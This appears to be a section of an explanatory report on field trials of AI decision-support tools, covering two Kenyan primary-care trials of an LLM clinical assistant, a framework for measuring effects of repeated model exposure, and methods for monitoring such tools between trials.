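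| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

These are large improvements, but the physicians could judge only what the officers had written down. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, typically 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from better records rather than better care, especially for history-taking. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which the error rates don't take into account.

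Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.234). Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to look for care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

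### The later randomised trial

A second trial at Penda measured patients' health more thoroughly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

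Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. The adjusted estimate needs caution because it points in the opposite direction from the raw rates and its interval is compatible with no effect.

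Experts again rated the officers' work more highly when the officers had the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high. Both studies found better recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but neither showed that patients recovered more often.

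The tool could still have a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from better advice when most patients recover anyway. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the first study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

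Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used the tool already. If they had learned from it, they would have made fewer errors even without it.

### Effects that change with repeated use

People may trust a model more after months of good advice, or stop reading its alerts after too many false ones. They may also learn from it, or lose skills they no longer practise. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate these possibilities. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials it reviews dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

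Let $Y_t(h,z)$ be the average result of people's decisions at time $t$. Here $h$ is 1 if they had the model for all their earlier decisions and 0 if they had it for none, and $z$ is 1 if they have it now and 0 if not. Suppose that after six months, doctors decide correctly in 70% of cases if they have never had the model, 80% if they are using it for the first time, 75% if they have always had it, and 66% if they had it for all their earlier decisions but have just lost it.

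| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global: always having the model instead of never | $Y_t(1,1)-Y_t(0,0)$ | +5 points |
| Immediate: having it for the first time | $Y_t(0,1)-Y_t(0,0)$ | +10 points |
| Habituation: being used to it instead of new to it | $Y_t(1,1)-Y_t(0,1)$ | −5 points |
| Skilling: losing it instead of never having had it | $Y_t(1,0)-Y_t(0,0)$ | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see a gain of 5 points but miss that half of the initial gain has disappeared and that doctors now do worse without the model than if they had never used it. The hospital could respond with training, or by showing the model's output only where it helps most. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, doctors would instead need practice before using the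 model on real patients.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the model, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it at different times. At each point, researchers can compare people who have just gained or lost the model with people whose access hasn't changed.

Many trials instead randomise each case, so the same person has help with some cases and not with others. This can give the wrong answer for permanent use, because nobody in the trial gets as used to the model as they would if they had it every time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's scenarios, people become more likely to agree with the model the more they have used it. Let $p$ be the share of cases with help, $\mu$ the model's accuracy, and $\beta$ the increase in agreement caused by full exposure. In a long trial, the error in the estimated global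 effect approaches

$$-(1-p)(2\mu-1)\,\beta.$$

Suppose a trial provides AI help on half the cases and the model is right 80% of the time. If full exposure raises agreement with the model by 20 percentage points, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. If people instead learn to ignore a model that is usually right, the trial overstates the benefit.

The bail trial randomised cases in this way. A judge who sees the assessment in half the cases might use it differently from one who always sees it, or might apply what they learned from it to cases where it is hidden. An earlier analysis found no evidence that one case influenced the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an influence.

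Their own design needs many more people, because each comparison uses only some of them. When behaviour changed strongly in simulations of growing agreement, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately overall than randomising cases alone. When behaviour changed weakly, it needed more than about 3,700. The second Kenyan trial had 103 decision-makers. An organisation of that size would usually have to give some people the model throughout and others never, which measures the global effect well but not the other three effects.

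The framework also assumes a fixed model that recommends a single action. Language models write free text and may adapt to each user, so Wang and Baiocchi leave them for future work. The framework's ideas still help interpret the Kenyan results. In the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% for officers who had the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% for the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. That is plausible, but the officers knew that the tool was monitoring them, and nobody removed it to test whether the improvement would last.

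### The price of field evidence

Field trials come closest to measuring decision value because they include the choices people make under ordinary pressure and the outcomes of those choices. Tests on written cases could not have shown that officers ignored many good alerts, or that better treatment plans produced no detectable change in recovery.

Such trials are also slow. The bail trial ran for two and a half years before the county began providing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later. The county had to decide whether to expand the assessment's use long before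 the full results were available.

Trials that measure rare outcomes are expensive because they need many patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled. They decided not to extend the trial. Researchers who can't enroll that many patients have to rely on more common outcomes that matter less, or on expert ratings of the decisions.

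The results apply most directly to one model in one workplace. By the time the second Kenyan trial appeared in 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models. A better model might give better advice, but officers could still ignore it. Penda also had regular audits and peer review before it introduced the tool. Clinics with weaker quality control might gain more from the tool, or might lack the staff to make it work.

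A trial that finds no benefit doesn't show that the model's output is useless, because officers may have received good advice too late or in a form they didn't trust.

### Monitoring between trials

Organisations can learn a lot between trials by recording what the model recommends even when nobody sees it. In Penda's shadow mode, the tool checked the control group's records without showing any alerts, so Penda could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the rates were similar, at 35% to 40%, which showed that officers were mostly not acting on the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster and coached the officers, the rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other.

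A falling alert rate is useful only if the alerts identify real errors, which Penda could check against the physicians' ratings. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with green. For the choice of tests, the figures were 29% for red and 31% for green, so that signal was almost unrelated to quality. Penda also told officers how their rates compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to write whatever would clear an alert. Regular blind reviews of a random sample of visits would help detect this.

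Language models can review far more visits than physicians can, but they may have the same biases as the tool. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% based on GPT-4.1's ratings and 13% based on physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers' notes may have become better suited to an AI reader. Models are therefore more useful for spotting sudden changes than for measuring the size of a benefit, unless physicians regularly check a sample of the models' ratings.

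Follow-up calls and safety reports cover harm that notes can miss. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the first study, and the reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In six cases, the tool's alerts might have prevented harm if officers had seen and followed them. Two of these patients died. One was in the control group, where the alerts were hidden, and the other was treated early in the study, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, but they can reveal faults that need fixing at once.

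A prediction that changes treatment can look more accurate while patients do worse, so tracking the model's accuracy alone isn't enough. A safer approach is to keep hiding the output in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, or from a few randomly chosen staff, where this is ethically acceptable. The organisation can then keep estimating how the model changes decisions, even when some outcomes are missing. When the developer releases a new version, the organisation can first run it in shadow mode and compare its advice with the old version's on the same cases. If the advice differs often, the earlier trial is weak evidence of the new version's effects.
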